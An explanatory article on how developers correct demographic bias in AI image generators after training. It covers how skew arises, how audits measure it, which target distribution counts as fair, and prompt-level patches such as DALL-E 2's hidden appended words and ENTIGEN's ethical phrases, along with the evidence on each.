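# Correcting demographic bias in AI image generators after training: how the fixes work and why they can fail or backfire

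## How image generators come to favour some groups, and how that is measured

A text-to-image model generates an image from a written description, called a prompt. Many prompts are underspecified, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", which leave the person's gender, race and age open. But the doctor in a realistic picture must have a particular face and skin colour. Over many pictures, the models tend to show some groups far more often than others, most commonly men and light-skinned people. A model's demographic skew is the gap between the mix of people it shows and the mix set by some stated standard, called the target distribution.

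Developers have mostly dealt with the skew after the main training run. Some use a prompt-level patch, which changes the text that reaches the image model but leaves the model as it is. Others use a model-level patch, which alters the finished model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) or its internal computation. These fixes can misfire, as in February 2024, when Google's Gemini drew Nazi-era German soldiers as people of colour.

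### From "a doctor" to a picture

When someone types "a doctor" into a product such as ChatGPT, a language model usually expands the request into a fuller prompt before the image model receives it. The language model's input also includes a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions on how to treat users' requests. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for software developers, gives the example of a request for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The expanded prompt adds details the user didn't request, including that both animals are cute and friendly and that the style is warm. In the same way, "a doctor" can become "a South Asian woman in her forties wearing a white coat".

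Prompt-level patches act at this point. The developer can put a diversity instruction (wording that asks for varied gender or ancestry) in the system prompt, or have software add one to the user's text. But according to a companion guide from OpenAI, developers can call its GPT-Image-2.5 models either directly or through a language model, so the same image model may receive two words from one app and a detailed paragraph from another.

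The text then passes to a text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers that guide image generation. CLIP, a widely used encoder, learned to match pictures with captions. Words that accompany similar pictures end up with similar numbers, so the numbers for "doctor" can be closer to those for "man" than to those for "woman" before image generation begins. One type of model-level patch adds a correction to these numbers. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of stereotyped defaults, compares this method, which it calls steering, with prompt rewriting.

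A diffusion model, such as OpenAI's DALL-E 3, starts with a frame of random noise and removes the noise in steps, each guided by the encoder's numbers. Different starting noise produces a different doctor from the same prompt. DALL-E 3's successor, 4o image generation, is autoregressive, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the model's risks and tests. It builds an image piece by piece, and each new piece depends on the text, the pieces so far and a random draw. Other model-level patches apply at this stage. A developer can retrain some of the weights on more varied pictures, or intervene in the computation while the image takes shape.

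The last stage is an output filter. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a language-model check that refuses some requests before generation, and a second model that blocks finished images that break policy. These checks look for things like sexual or violent content. They can't add people who are missing, but they can shift the mix of people shown if they stop some kinds of request more often than others. When Dai and colleagues sent prompts that named no group to Google's Nano Banana 2, the system returned no image for 21.2% of requests, and most of the missing images were for prompts from their race, religion and profession categories.

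With this many components, it is hard to tell which one produced a given skew. An outsider who tests a closed product measures the combined effect of the image model and any patches around it.

### How a default forms

The image model learns from a very large collection of images paired with captions, which developers have mostly gathered from the web. To train a diffusion model, software takes a picture, adds random noise to it, and has the network predict that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. It then adjusts the weights to make the error smaller. With *x*ₜ for the picture at noise level *t*, *c* for the caption, ε for the noise that the software added and ε̂ for the network's prediction, training minimises the average of

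‖ε − ε̂(*x*ₜ, *t*, *c*)‖²

Gender and race appear nowhere in this formula. But when the picture is almost all noise, the network has little to go on except the caption, and the best prediction leans towards whatever pictures usually came with captions like it. If 70% of the pictures captioned "doctor" show men, a network that learned its data perfectly would draw men about 70% of the time. In symbols, where *g* stands for the apparent gender of the person shown:

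P(image | "doctor") = Σ P(*g* | "doctor") × P(image | "doctor", *g*)

The first factor in the sum is the model's default. The network stores it only implicitly, spread across its weights, so nobody can look it up and change it like a setting.

An image generator's defaults may be more skewed than its training images, partly because people who write captions tend to mention a trait when it departs from what they expect. A picture of a man may be captioned "doctor" and a picture of a woman "female doctor", so the model comes to associate "doctor" on its own more with men. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) cites related evidence from Wolfe and Caliskan, who found that CLIP gave the plain label "person" preferentially to white and male faces.

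Another reason is guidance, a common setting that strengthens the prompt's influence on the image, so that pictures match the text more closely but vary less. In an idealised case, men and women are equally common in the training pictures overall, but 70% of the doctors are men, which is odds of 7 to 3. Doubling the prompt's influence squares those odds to 49 to 9, raising the share of men to 84%. Real systems follow this arithmetic only loosely.

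### Counting the people in the pictures

To measure skew, an auditor has to generate many images from the same prompt, since one picture of a male doctor is not evidence of it. The auditor then labels the apparent gender, race or skin tone of each person shown and compares each group's share with some standard.

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, used this method to test four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available models. They generated 100 images per occupation with each version, using 20 occupations and five neutral phrasings such as "a headshot of a surgeon", for a total of 8,000 images. A program called DeepFace labelled each image as a man or a woman, and it labelled 76.4% as men. Compared with US labour statistics, the models under-represented women by 20 to 31 percentage points on average, depending on the version. Women make up 48% of US scientists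 in those statistics, but 1–18% of the scientists in the images.

The result of such an audit depends partly on the number of images, the wording of the prompts and the standard used for comparison. With 100 images, a share near one half has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Before building the occupational portraits in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a dataset of AI-generated images, the researchers made 134 trial images with Midjourney without stating a gender. Men appeared in 82.1% of the images whose prompt named the occupation and in 65.7% of those whose prompt described the role. Gupta and Brown used 46% women as their standard for "cleaner", a weighted average of the shares for janitors (29%) and housekeeping cleaners (89%), and they warn readers to treat it with caution. There is a separate dispute over whether workforce shares are the right standard.

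In an earlier audit, *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues avoided labelling individual pictures. They generated 2,040 reference images from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, sorted them by visual similarity into 24 clusters, and checked which clusters the pictures of 146 professions fell into. For the middle fifth of professions, where women hold about 47% of US jobs, 32% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell into clusters associated with the word "woman", compared with 6% for DALL-E 2. The audit compared the pictures with the workforce, not with the training pictures, so it can't show whether the models exaggerated imbalances in their data or copied them.

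### OpenAI's figures, and how to read an entropy

Developers rarely publish numbers of this kind about their own products. OpenAI did so in March 2025, when it compared DALL-E 3 with 4o image generation on underspecified prompts and drew 20 samples for each. These are its results for prompts that describe one person:

| | DALL-E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
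| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Gender: entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Gender: heterogeneous outputs | 35% | 46% |
| Race: entropy | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Race: heterogeneous outputs | 52% | 85% |

The newer model was less skewed on every row, though it still drew nearly four men for each woman. Black people rose from 0% to 19% of the individuals shown, while East Asian people fell from 7% to 2%. Neither model showed anyone in the darkest of the four skin-tone categories. Prompts for groups, such as three construction workers, produced a more even gender split, with 61% men for DALL-E 3 and 56% for the newer model.

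The frequency of heterogeneous outputs is the share of prompts for which the 20 images include more than one value of the trait, such as both men and women. It depends heavily on the number of images per prompt. If a model draws women 5% of the time for some prompt, the chance that at least one woman appears is 64% in 20 images (1 − 0.95²⁰) and 23% in five. Figures from two audits are therefore comparable only when both used the same number of images per prompt.

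Normalised Shannon entropy measures how evenly the images spread over the categories. With *K* categories and shares *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, it is

H = −(Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ) / log *K*

It equals 0 when every image falls in one category and 1 when all the categories are equally common. For two genders and logarithms to base 2 the denominator is 1, and DALL-E 3's split of 86% to 14% works out as follows:

0.86 × 0.218 + 0.14 × 2.837 = 0.187 + 0.397 ≈ 0.58

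OpenAI reports 0.17, probably because it computed an entropy for each prompt and averaged the results, although it does not say so. Averaging by prompt can give a very different answer from pooling all the images. If 86 prompts out of 100 always yield men and the other 14 always yield women, the pooled images have an entropy of 0.58, but each prompt has an entropy of 0, so the average is also 0. If every prompt instead yields 86% men, both figures are 0.58. For the same pooled split, the average can fall anywhere between 0 and 0.58.

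DALL-E 3 produced both genders for only 35% of prompts, so the other 65% had an entropy of zero. The 35% must have averaged about 0.49, roughly the entropy of 18 images of one gender and 2 of the other. The pooled share of 86% doesn't show that, for most of these prompts, a user who repeated the prompt 20 times would have seen only one gender.

Entropy does not show which group is favoured, so 86% women would score the same as 86% men. It is highest when all groups are equally represented, which for race means seven equal shares, and few real populations have that mix. OpenAI says its data do not imply one correct balance, and it ran a separate test for historical groups whose make-up is fixed.

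### Labels inferred from looks

All of these shares depend on software that assigns an identity to a face. Luccioni and colleagues argue that because the people in generated images do not exist, they have no gender or ethnicity, only features that viewers read as signs of one. A label of "woman" records how a classifier sorted an image. Most classifiers have only two gender labels and a short list of races, so an audit that uses them can't count non-binary people.

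Even within the categories it uses, DeepFace can mislabel faces, because it learned mainly from real photographs and generated faces may differ from those. Gupta and Brown checked it by having one author label 50 images by eye, and the two agreed on 48. A sample of 50 is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 87% to 99%, and there was no second reviewer. They acknowledge both weaknesses. Their main result, a large majority of men, still holds, because DeepFace would have had to label more than half of the women as men to turn an even split into 76.4% men. Smaller differences are less certain. The share of men fell from 77.0% in the oldest Stable Diffusion version to 70.1% in the newest, but a good part of that drop could come from the classifier handling the two image styles differently.

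Classifiers may also make more errors on some groups than others. Balestrio cites the 2018 *Gender Shades* audit, in which commercial gender classifiers were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong on more than 30% of darker-skinned women. A classifier like that could label some darker-skinned women as men, so an image generator that drew more of these women could appear to have drawn more men.

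Measuring skin colour directly avoids racial categories, but lighting and make-up can distort the result. Balestrio corrected each image for the colour of its light, masked out eyes and lips, and matched the remaining skin to the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). Women measured darker than men, and Balestrio suspects that blush and warm-toned make-up are partly responsible. Skin-tone measurements can also be hard to reconcile with racial classifications. For the prompt "a person", one Google model's images averaged 5.1 on the Monk scale, about the middle, yet DeepFace classed 95.9% of that model's images as white.

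A correction can also make the labels harder to assign. *Strike a POSE* (2026), a study of how four open generators depict men and women in the same jobs, tested one that kept the requested gender but softened its visual signs. Afterwards, a second image-describing model labelled 21% of the women as ambiguous in gender, up from 13%. If a before-and-after comparison relies on one classifier, a change in style can therefore look like a change in who appears.

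### Audits of newer products

Evidence of demographic bias in recent image generators comes mainly from outside the companies that make them. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, for example, reports results for categories such as violence and extremism, but not for gender, race or skin tone.

Balestrio generated 3,200 images by giving neutral prompts to the January 2026 versions of two commercial models. The prompts were "a person", "a human being", "an individual" or "someone", plus the word "photorealistic", with no occupation named. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced women 93.7% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced men 70.6% of the time. The face-analysis tool DeepFace classed about 96% of the people from both models as white, and none of those in Google's 1,600 images as Black.

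The OpenAI model's gender split varied widely around its average, depending on the prompt. "A human being" produced 99.2% men and "someone" produced 72.5% women, although most users would treat the two phrases as interchangeable. Balestrio suggests that Google's female majority may be an over-correction of an older male skew. This is a guess, since he could see only the outputs, but it would fit a patch that adjusted for gender but not race.

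Several tools still show the older pattern for doctors. *Seeing Is Believing?* compares images of 30 medical specialties from Deep AI and Microsoft Designer with the workforce of the National Health Service in England. Men made up 82% of the doctors in the images but 47% of the real ones, and neither tool produced any female general practitioners. *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions* reports that four image models showed mostly male, light-skinned staff in anaesthesia and intensive care, with the least variety in senior posts. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) also found mostly male doctors and mostly female nurses, though it used only ten images per occupation from each model.

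Dai and colleagues tested GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, both newer than the models Balestrio tested. They used prompts that left the relevant trait open and rated each image from 0 to 5 by how strongly it showed a known stereotype. GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49 and Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16. For a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom, both drew a white couple. The scores don't measure how often each group appears, and the prompts were deliberately hard. Dai and colleagues kept 1,831 of 4,705 candidates because another model, Qwen-Image, had already leaned towards the stereotype on them. Even so, the same scenes brought out similar defaults in models from different companies.

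## What a fair set of images would be

Measuring demographic skew requires choosing a target distribution first. If 80% of the doctors a model generates look white, that figure is evidence of bias only when compared with another, such as the white share of US doctors or of the world's population, and those two comparisons would lead to very different conclusions. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) uses "bias" for a measured disparity and reserves "fairness" for work that also names the standard the images should meet.

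The question of what would be fair arises for underspecified prompts, which leave people's demographic traits open. A constrained prompt, such as "the US Founding Fathers", doesn't state these traits, but its subject determines them.

### Twenty doctors, two targets

*Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) describes a system that queries a language model for statistics on the people a prompt refers to. For "doctor", the language model returned 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. In a set of 20 images, that is about 11 White doctors, 4 Asian, 1 Black and 4 other. Equal shares would be 5 of each.

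To score a set against a target, Nizam and Davis use an alignment error, where *p*ᵢ is a group's share of the images and *q*ᵢ is its share in the target:

Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)²

An exact match scores 0. The two sets of doctors score as follows:

| White / Asian / Black / other | Error against equal shares | Error against the doctor statistics |
|---|---|---|
| 5 / 5 / 5 / 5 | 0 | 0.134 |
| 11 / 4 / 1 / 4 | 0.135 | 0.0001 |

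Each set passes one test and fails the other, and the two failures are almost the same size. A developer who moved from the second set to the first could truthfully report having removed the skew or having introduced it, depending on which test they used.

An auditor also has to decide how far a set of images can be from the target and still count as fair. If a generator picked each doctor's group at random with equal chances, sets of 20 would still have an average error of about 0.04 relative to a 5/5/5/5 split. Smith and colleagues call a target with a stated tolerance "threshold fairness", and they find that most of the work they survey does not set one.

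Small sets are especially likely to leave out rare groups. If each image has a 5.8% chance of showing a Black doctor, about 30% of randomly drawn 20-image sets would include none. For a product that shows four pictures at a time, rounding the same statistics gives the four groups 2, 1, 0 and 1 pictures. If the product filled every batch this way, it would match the statistics as closely as four pictures allow, but its users would never see a Black doctor.

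### Five candidate targets

Many researchers aim for equal shares. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, call this perhaps the most intuitive target, and ChatGPT's system prompt reportedly once instructed it to depict different ancestries with equal probability. Equal shares require no statistics, so they work for "a happy person" as well as for "a doctor", and they don't reproduce past exclusion from a profession. But the result depends on the list of groups. White people get 25% of the images with the four groups above, 17% with the six that AlDahoul and colleagues use, and 14% with the seven in OpenAI's 2025 tests. No fact determines which list is right, and a category such as "other" doesn't specify whom to draw.

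In July 2022, OpenAI chose the world's population as its target. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique meant to make images for prompts such as "firefighter" reflect the diversity of the world's people more accurately. The best argument for this target is that people in many countries use the same model, and a prompt that names no place gives no reason to prefer American firefighters to Indian ones. But few fire stations have the world's mix of people, so the images would look unrealistic to most of the users who asked for them. OpenAI's own check didn't measure whether the images matched the world's population. It found that users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique, a result that almost any varied mix could have produced.

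Gupta and Brown used the actual workforce as the standard in their audit of Stable Diffusion. Viewers who generalise from images that meet this standard end up with roughly true beliefs, and anyone can check the images against published tables. But those tables partly reflect whom schools and employers kept out, and images that match them present the result as normal. Rumman Chowdhury, a responsible AI fellow at Harvard, holds that AI should reflect the world we want to see, according to Marketplace's *Solutions to AI image bias raise their own ethical questions* (2023). Even Nizam and Davis, who offer statistics as an option, set aside US arrest records for "a person suspected of a crime", because those reflect things like policing patterns. Many other prompts, including "a happy person", have no reliable statistics.

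Adobe's image generator, Firefly, aims to show people typical of the region where the user makes the image. Adobe's *Reducing biased and harmful outcomes in generative AI* describes doing this for prompts such as "woman" by assigning values to how race or skin tone varies across regions. Designers in Lagos and Oslo probably work mostly for people nearby, and under this target neither gets an American default. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) make the related argument that realistic street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should show the mix of people found in those cities.

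But the demographics of a country's doctors can differ from those of its population. Marketplace calculates that about 14% of Firefly's American doctors should be Black, compared with 6% of real ones. In a set of 20, that is three Black doctors, compared with one under the workforce figures and five under equal shares. Location is also a poor guide to the audience. On Adobe's forum, the user itsf999 (2025), in *Alle Fotos mit Personen enthalten zumeist farbige Menschen*, complained that Firefly filled group pictures mostly with people of colour, though the user lived in Europe and had almost entirely white clients. The reply marked as correct said that Firefly goes by the user's location, or the VPN's location if the user has one, and advised naming an ethnicity in the prompt. The user answered that Firefly had rejected one such prompt without giving a reason.

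Leaving the model as it is can look neutral, since nobody has to pick a mix and no company imposes its politics on the pictures. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports using this baseline only to correct for the company's own data filters, which had created or amplified demographic bias. OpenAI tried to keep the filtered model from being more biased than the unfiltered one. It did not present the unfiltered mix as fair, and it called correcting the original data a difficult problem that it was still studying.

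This target is problematic because models differ so much. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* compares 400 pictures of hospital executives from each of three products. Its reviewers counted men in 86.5% of the pictures from DALL-E, 69.5% from Midjourney and 50.3% from Google's Imagen. Patches may explain some of that spread, but so may differences in data, filters and training, and no one combination of these is the natural starting point.

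### Balance in one picture and across many

A target for a whole set of pictures doesn't specify how to distribute people among them. For example, eight pictures of four doctors could each show one doctor from each of four groups, or each show four doctors from a single group, with two pictures per group. Both sets have eight doctors per group and the same alignment error, but they look very different to a viewer.

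Asking for every group in every picture is much stricter than asking for a balanced set of pictures. If a generator picked each of the four doctors independently, with every group equally likely, all four groups would appear together in only 9% of the pictures. With the doctor statistics above, they would appear together in 3%. A patch that adds "diverse" to every prompt for several people therefore produces scenes that would be rare under either distribution.

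Baum and Villasenor found this difference when they tested DALL-E 3 in spring 2024. For "a group of rich people", the expanded prompt could include "a diverse group", and slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed some variety in skin tone. Without "a group of", the prompt no longer seemed to get this addition, and the pictures of "rich people" generally lacked ethnic diversity. For "a successful person", where only balance across pictures is possible, all 20 images appeared to show young white men. The expanded prompts for these images didn't mention ethnicity, gender or age, so those traits came from the image model.

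When a prompt asks for one person, a user who generates a single image sees only one person, whatever the target is. The target is visible only across many images, whether they come from one user or from all the users of a product.

### Whether to intervene at all

The case for changing the defaults usually rests on three claims. Pictures influence what viewers believe about the groups in them. The models' defaults exaggerate real differences, so they encourage false beliefs. Developers are responsible for those defaults because their decisions helped produce them and because they can change them.

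Even if all of this is true, it supports correcting the images only until they match the real figures. A developer who wants equal shares needs a further argument, such as Chowdhury's view that pictures should show the world as it ought to be.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* contains the most direct test of influence on viewers. The researchers asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. Participants first saw sets of six real faces, one from each of six combinations of race and gender, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed the generated headshots, three at a time for a second and a half, and repeated the task. They chose white men 32.4% of the time before seeing the headshots and 38.2% afterward. In a control group that looked at fractals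 instead, the rate went from 28.4% to 27.3%. A follow-up experiment replicated the effect.

Six points is a modest shift, and the researchers don't know how long it lasts. Some participants may also have guessed what the study was about, since they had to choose a financial manager right after seeing pictures of them. The comparison with fractals doesn't rule that out.

AlDahoul and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments in which participants saw six pictures and then estimated a share, such as the percentage of US accountants who are men or of Middle Eastern men who have beards. Compared with the answers of people who saw no pictures, varied pictures reduced bias in all four experiments, and stereotyped pictures increased it in three. In the fourth, which asked about race in professions, six white faces had no significant effect. Whether the captions credited an AI or an artist made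 no significant difference, which suggests that a "made by AI" label would not protect viewers. The experiments didn't compare answers with the true percentages, so they don't show that varied pictures made anyone more accurate.

Some evidence covers decisions as well as estimates. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) cites work by Guilbeault and colleagues in which searching Google for pictures of occupations amplified gender bias in participants' beliefs and hiring preferences. That work used search results rather than generated images, but people see both in much the same way.

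*Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, by Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), is the main evidence on the other side. They showed 600 people a mock photo search with errors in it. Some errors fitted a stereotype (women wrongly tagged with an oven), some went against one (men with an oven), and some had nothing to do with one (women with a bowl). After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no significant differences in participants' beliefs, attitudes or behaviour, which they measured partly by having people tag and caption photos. They suspect that such effects are too diffuse and slow to detect in a single session. Unlike the other experiments, theirs showed people mislabelled objects that invoke a familiar stereotype, with no information about how many women hold a job. The result doesn't contradict the finding that skewed pictures shift estimates of such numbers, but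 it is a reason to doubt that a brief exposure changes much else.

Wang and colleagues did find another kind of harm. In a separate survey, women rated errors that fit a stereotype about one point more harmful than neutral ones on a scale from 0 to 9, while men showed no clear difference. A developer could act on that alone, whether or not the errors affect beliefs. But in a later survey of 300 people, men were more upset by errors that broke a stereotype, particularly those involving things people wear, such as lipstick on a man. A developer who went only by reported offence would therefore sometimes have a reason not to make a correction. Wang and colleagues conclude that harm can't be the only guide.

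Default images exaggerate demographic imbalances for many prompts, but not all. Smith and colleagues cite an audit by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of US workforce figures. They also cite a case where the prompt "engineer" produced about 10% women, although the training data had 25%. Of the generated financial managers, 85% were white men, while men of all races make up 44.3% of financial managers in the United States.

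SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, appears to have made gender less balanced than in its training data and race more balanced. AlDahoul and colleagues used it to generate 10,000 images of "a person" and compared them with 88,714 faces from the training data. Men made up half of the people in the data but 65% of those in the generated images, while the share of white people fell from 63% to 47%. These faces came only from high-resolution pictures whose text contained words such as "person" or "woman", so they may not match everything the model learned from. The Google model that drew mostly women in Balestrio's audit can't be exaggerating a real majority of men. Developers would therefore have to check each model and type of prompt before assuming which way to correct.

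The claim that developers are responsible is the easiest of the three to support. OpenAI's filters unintentionally changed who appeared in its images, and the company could measure the change and counteract it. One reply is that the skew comes from the web, and that users who want someone else can say so in the prompt. Prompting helps those users if the product accepts the request, but it does nothing for people who later see the picture in an advertisement. In Chowdhury's example of a job advert for a bartender, other people may not bother to apply if the generated bartenders are always white men. A developer that corrects the skew is also responsible for the errors its correction introduces.

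The evidence supports a reasonable case for reducing defaults that exaggerate, but the case is weaker than it would be if confident claims about harm were justified, because nobody has shown that the effects on viewers last. The evidence also doesn't show which of the five targets to choose.

### Letting the user declare the target

Nizam and Davis let the user make that choice. The user can ask for equal shares, shares based on statistics for a country or the whole world, or a custom mix. If the request calls for statistics, a language model (GPT-4o in their tests) returns a list of groups with their shares, its sources and a confidence score. The system writes a separate prompt for each group, such as "a doctor who is Asian", and uses it for about *q*ᵢ × *N* of the *N* images, where *q*ᵢ is the group's target share. When the language model finds no reliable figures, as for "a smiling person",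 the system uses equal shares of six skin types, unless the user has set another mix. It saves the target, the prompts and the sources so that others can check them.

The audit then measures skin tone. Software finds each face, calculates a colour value from the skin and assigns a type on the Fitzpatrick dermatological scale, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). For most results, Nizam and Davis merge the six types into light, medium and dark.

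They tested 30 occupations and six other descriptions. On Realistic Vision, a variant of Stable Diffusion, the original prompts produced under 2% dark-skinned people (types V and VI) in high-status jobs such as judge and surgeon, and over 48% in low-status jobs such as janitor. With equal shares as the target, the high-status figure rose to 30%. The average error against equal thirds of light, medium and dark fell from 0.129 to 0.030. For a sense of scale, a split of 63/19/19 has an error of about 0.129, and one of 47/26/26 has an error of about 0.030. The average also fell on the three other models they tried, from 0.147 to 0.013 on SDXL Turbo and from 0.029 to 0.007 on DALL-E 2. (Some of the percentage improvements printed for DALL-E 2 don't follow from the errors beside them, so the raw errors are the safer guide.)

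Two earlier methods did worse than no correction in the same test. EntiGen, which adds fixed wording to the prompt, had an average error of 0.378, and ITI-GEN, which learns additions to the prompt from reference photographs, had 0.335. Both overshot towards dark skin. Nizam and Davis think this is because captions mention dark skin more often than light skin, so asking for dark skin has a strong effect and asking for light skin has little. They ran the comparison themselves, using their own prompts and measurements, so an independent repeat would make it more convincing. Their own method can have the same problem, because dividing up the prompts sets how many request each group but doesn't guarantee how many images show that group.

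A language model can also misreport a statistic or take it from a biased source, and the error then passes into the images even though the statistic comes with a confidence score. The method also doesn't ensure that a target is fair. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that users could declare an exclusionary target, and their stress test shows that the system would follow it closely. They set a target of 80% Black, 10% Indian, 5% white and 5% Asian for high-status jobs, and 43 of the 50 images showed the darkest skin type.

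That test also exposes the method's main weakness, which is that the prompts name races while the audit measures skin tone. None of the 50 images fell into types IV or V, although the skin of real Black and Indian people varies far more than that. Nizam and Davis chose skin tone because software can measure it, whereas nobody can reliably tell race from a face, and they say that matching one doesn't guarantee matching the other. The mismatch also affects their main results. For the occupations, "equal shares" meant equal numbers of prompts for each racial group, but they calculated the error against equal thirds of light, medium and dark skin. Equal numbers of White, Asian, Black and "other" doctors won't necessarily produce those thirds.

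The audit is therefore most reliable when the user sets the target in skin tones. For "a person suspected of a crime" and similar prompts, which used the fallback, every skin type came within two percentage points of its target. If a user asks for doctors as they are in reality, the records would show a request for 11, 4, 1 and 4, but the measurement could show only whether the doctors had become lighter or darker overall.

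## Changing the prompt

A developer who has chosen a target distribution can try to reach it by adding words to the prompt, but this works only to the extent that the image model responds to those words.

### Hidden words in DALL-E 2

OpenAI announced the first well-known patch on July 18, 2022, saying that DALL-E 2's images would better reflect the world's population. It disclosed only that the technique worked "at the system level" on prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) recounts how a Twitter user, Andy Baio, worked out how the technique operated the same day. He typed the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells", and DALL-E 2 returned people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian".

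If software adds "black" to the end of the prompt "a person holding a sign that says", the image model receives "a person holding a sign that says black" and paints the last word on the sign. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) describes similar results from Richard Zhang of Adobe Research, including a man captioned "BLACK MALE" from a prompt that asked for a stick figure. Jamie Simon, of the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that legible text rarely appears in generated images unless it is in the prompt.

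An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed that when a prompt described a generic person, the system added a race and a gender "with weights based on the world's population". Two users who typed "a firefighter" could therefore receive pictures made from different prompts.

It is hard to tell how well this worked, because the twelvefold rise in the share of users who called the images diverse could be from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

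Offert and Phan object that the patch fixed the user's prompt instead of the model. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called it a sticking plaster in New Scientist's report. They are right that the model kept its old default, which would have returned whenever the software failed to recognise an underspecified prompt. But a patch that reliably varied the firefighters' demographics would still have changed the pictures people saw.

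### Appended ethical phrases

Researchers also tried adding a statement of principle that names no group. In *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*, Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022) built ENTIGEN, a set of 246 prompts covering professions, objects such as suits and make-up, and weddings. To "a photo of a doctor" they might add "if all individuals can be a doctor irrespective of their gender". As a control, they added moral statements unrelated to gender, skin colour or culture, such as "if honesty is the best policy".

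They tested three openly available models and scored how uneven the results were. If a profession's images show *a* men and *b* women, the score across all professions is

Σ |*a* − *b*| / Σ (*a* + *b*)

It is 0 when men and women are equally common in every profession, and 1 when each profession shows only one gender. These are the scores for professions, with CLIP labelling the gender:

| Phrase added | minDALL-E | DALL-E mini | Stable Diffusion |
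|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| "...irrespective of their gender" | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| "if all genders can be..." | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| "if honesty is the best policy" | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| "if compassion is the basis of morality" | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The first gender phrase reduced the skew in all three models. But the second increased it in minDALL-E, and on DALL-E mini the sentence about compassion reduced it more than either gender phrase. These results are hard to explain if the models were responding to the meaning of the phrases. Some of the differences may also be noise, since CLIP agreed with human annotators on only 78–85% of gender labels.

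The phrases could also overshoot. With the gender phrase, Stable Diffusion drew more women than men as police officers, and DALL-E mini drew men wearing make-up. Image quality suffered in some cases. Annotators judged an average of 8.5 of Stable Diffusion's nine pictures per profession to be good and true to the prompt, but the average fell to 3 when the gender phrase was added. Bansal and colleagues say they are not recommending the phrases as a practical way to reduce bias.

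They searched the training captions for clues to what the models were responding to. The phrase "irrespective of their gender" appeared only once, so the captions don't explain its effect. The word "culture" appeared with "Indian" 394 times, "Chinese" 322 times and "Western" 75 times. A request for a wedding "from diverse cultures" could therefore produce more non-Western weddings simply because "culture" usually accompanied pictures of them.

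Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, in *Diversity is Not a One-Way Street*, tested this suspicion by using the skin-colour phrase where dark-skinned people were already over-represented. They paired "a lawyer" with "a felon", "a wealthy person" with "a low-income person", and a person in a suit with one in a basketball jersey. Each of the six prompts had three versions: the original, one with the phrase "if all individuals can be [X] irrespective of skin color", and one with just "skin color". They generated 12 images per version with DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion XL (216 images, apparently for each system) and rated the skin tones themselves.

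For the lawyer, the wealthy person and the suit, the full phrase produced darker skin, as intended, and in Midjourney and Stable Diffusion every lawyer had dark skin. For the felon and the other two prompts that already leaned towards dark skin, the phrase increased the over-representation. Adding only "skin color" had much the same effect as the full phrase, so the effect probably came from those two words, regardless of the grammar around them.

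Fraser and colleagues trace this to image captions, which mention skin colour mainly when it isn't white. When they searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images, for "skin color", they found mostly darker-skinned people. A search for "gender" mostly returned covers of gender-studies textbooks, which may be why a similar phrase about gender gave less conclusive results.

This pilot study used few images per prompt, and the researchers picked prompts they knew would produce skewed pictures. But the effect was large and ran in the same direction in all three systems. It also fits Nizam and Davis's later comparison, in which ENTIGEN's wording overshot towards dark skin. DALL-E 2 had the mildest skew before any phrase was added, presumably because of OpenAI's patch. This is some outside evidence that the hidden words helped.

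### Rewriting by a language model

In DALL-E 3, released in October 2023, ChatGPT expands the user's request before the image is generated. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the people in users' images tended to be white, young and female in an early trial, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to describe more varied people when the request didn't specify their demographics.

A language model that rewrites the prompt can avoid some of the problems caused by appending words. It can put "a South Asian woman" where the prompt mentions the person, so the generator doesn't draw the words on a sign, and it can describe each member of a group separately. But it can also misjudge what needs describing. In one of OpenAI's own examples, the model added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman to the potato citizens in a scene of tiny potato kings. OpenAI calls this over-grounding and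 says it was a particular problem in early versions.

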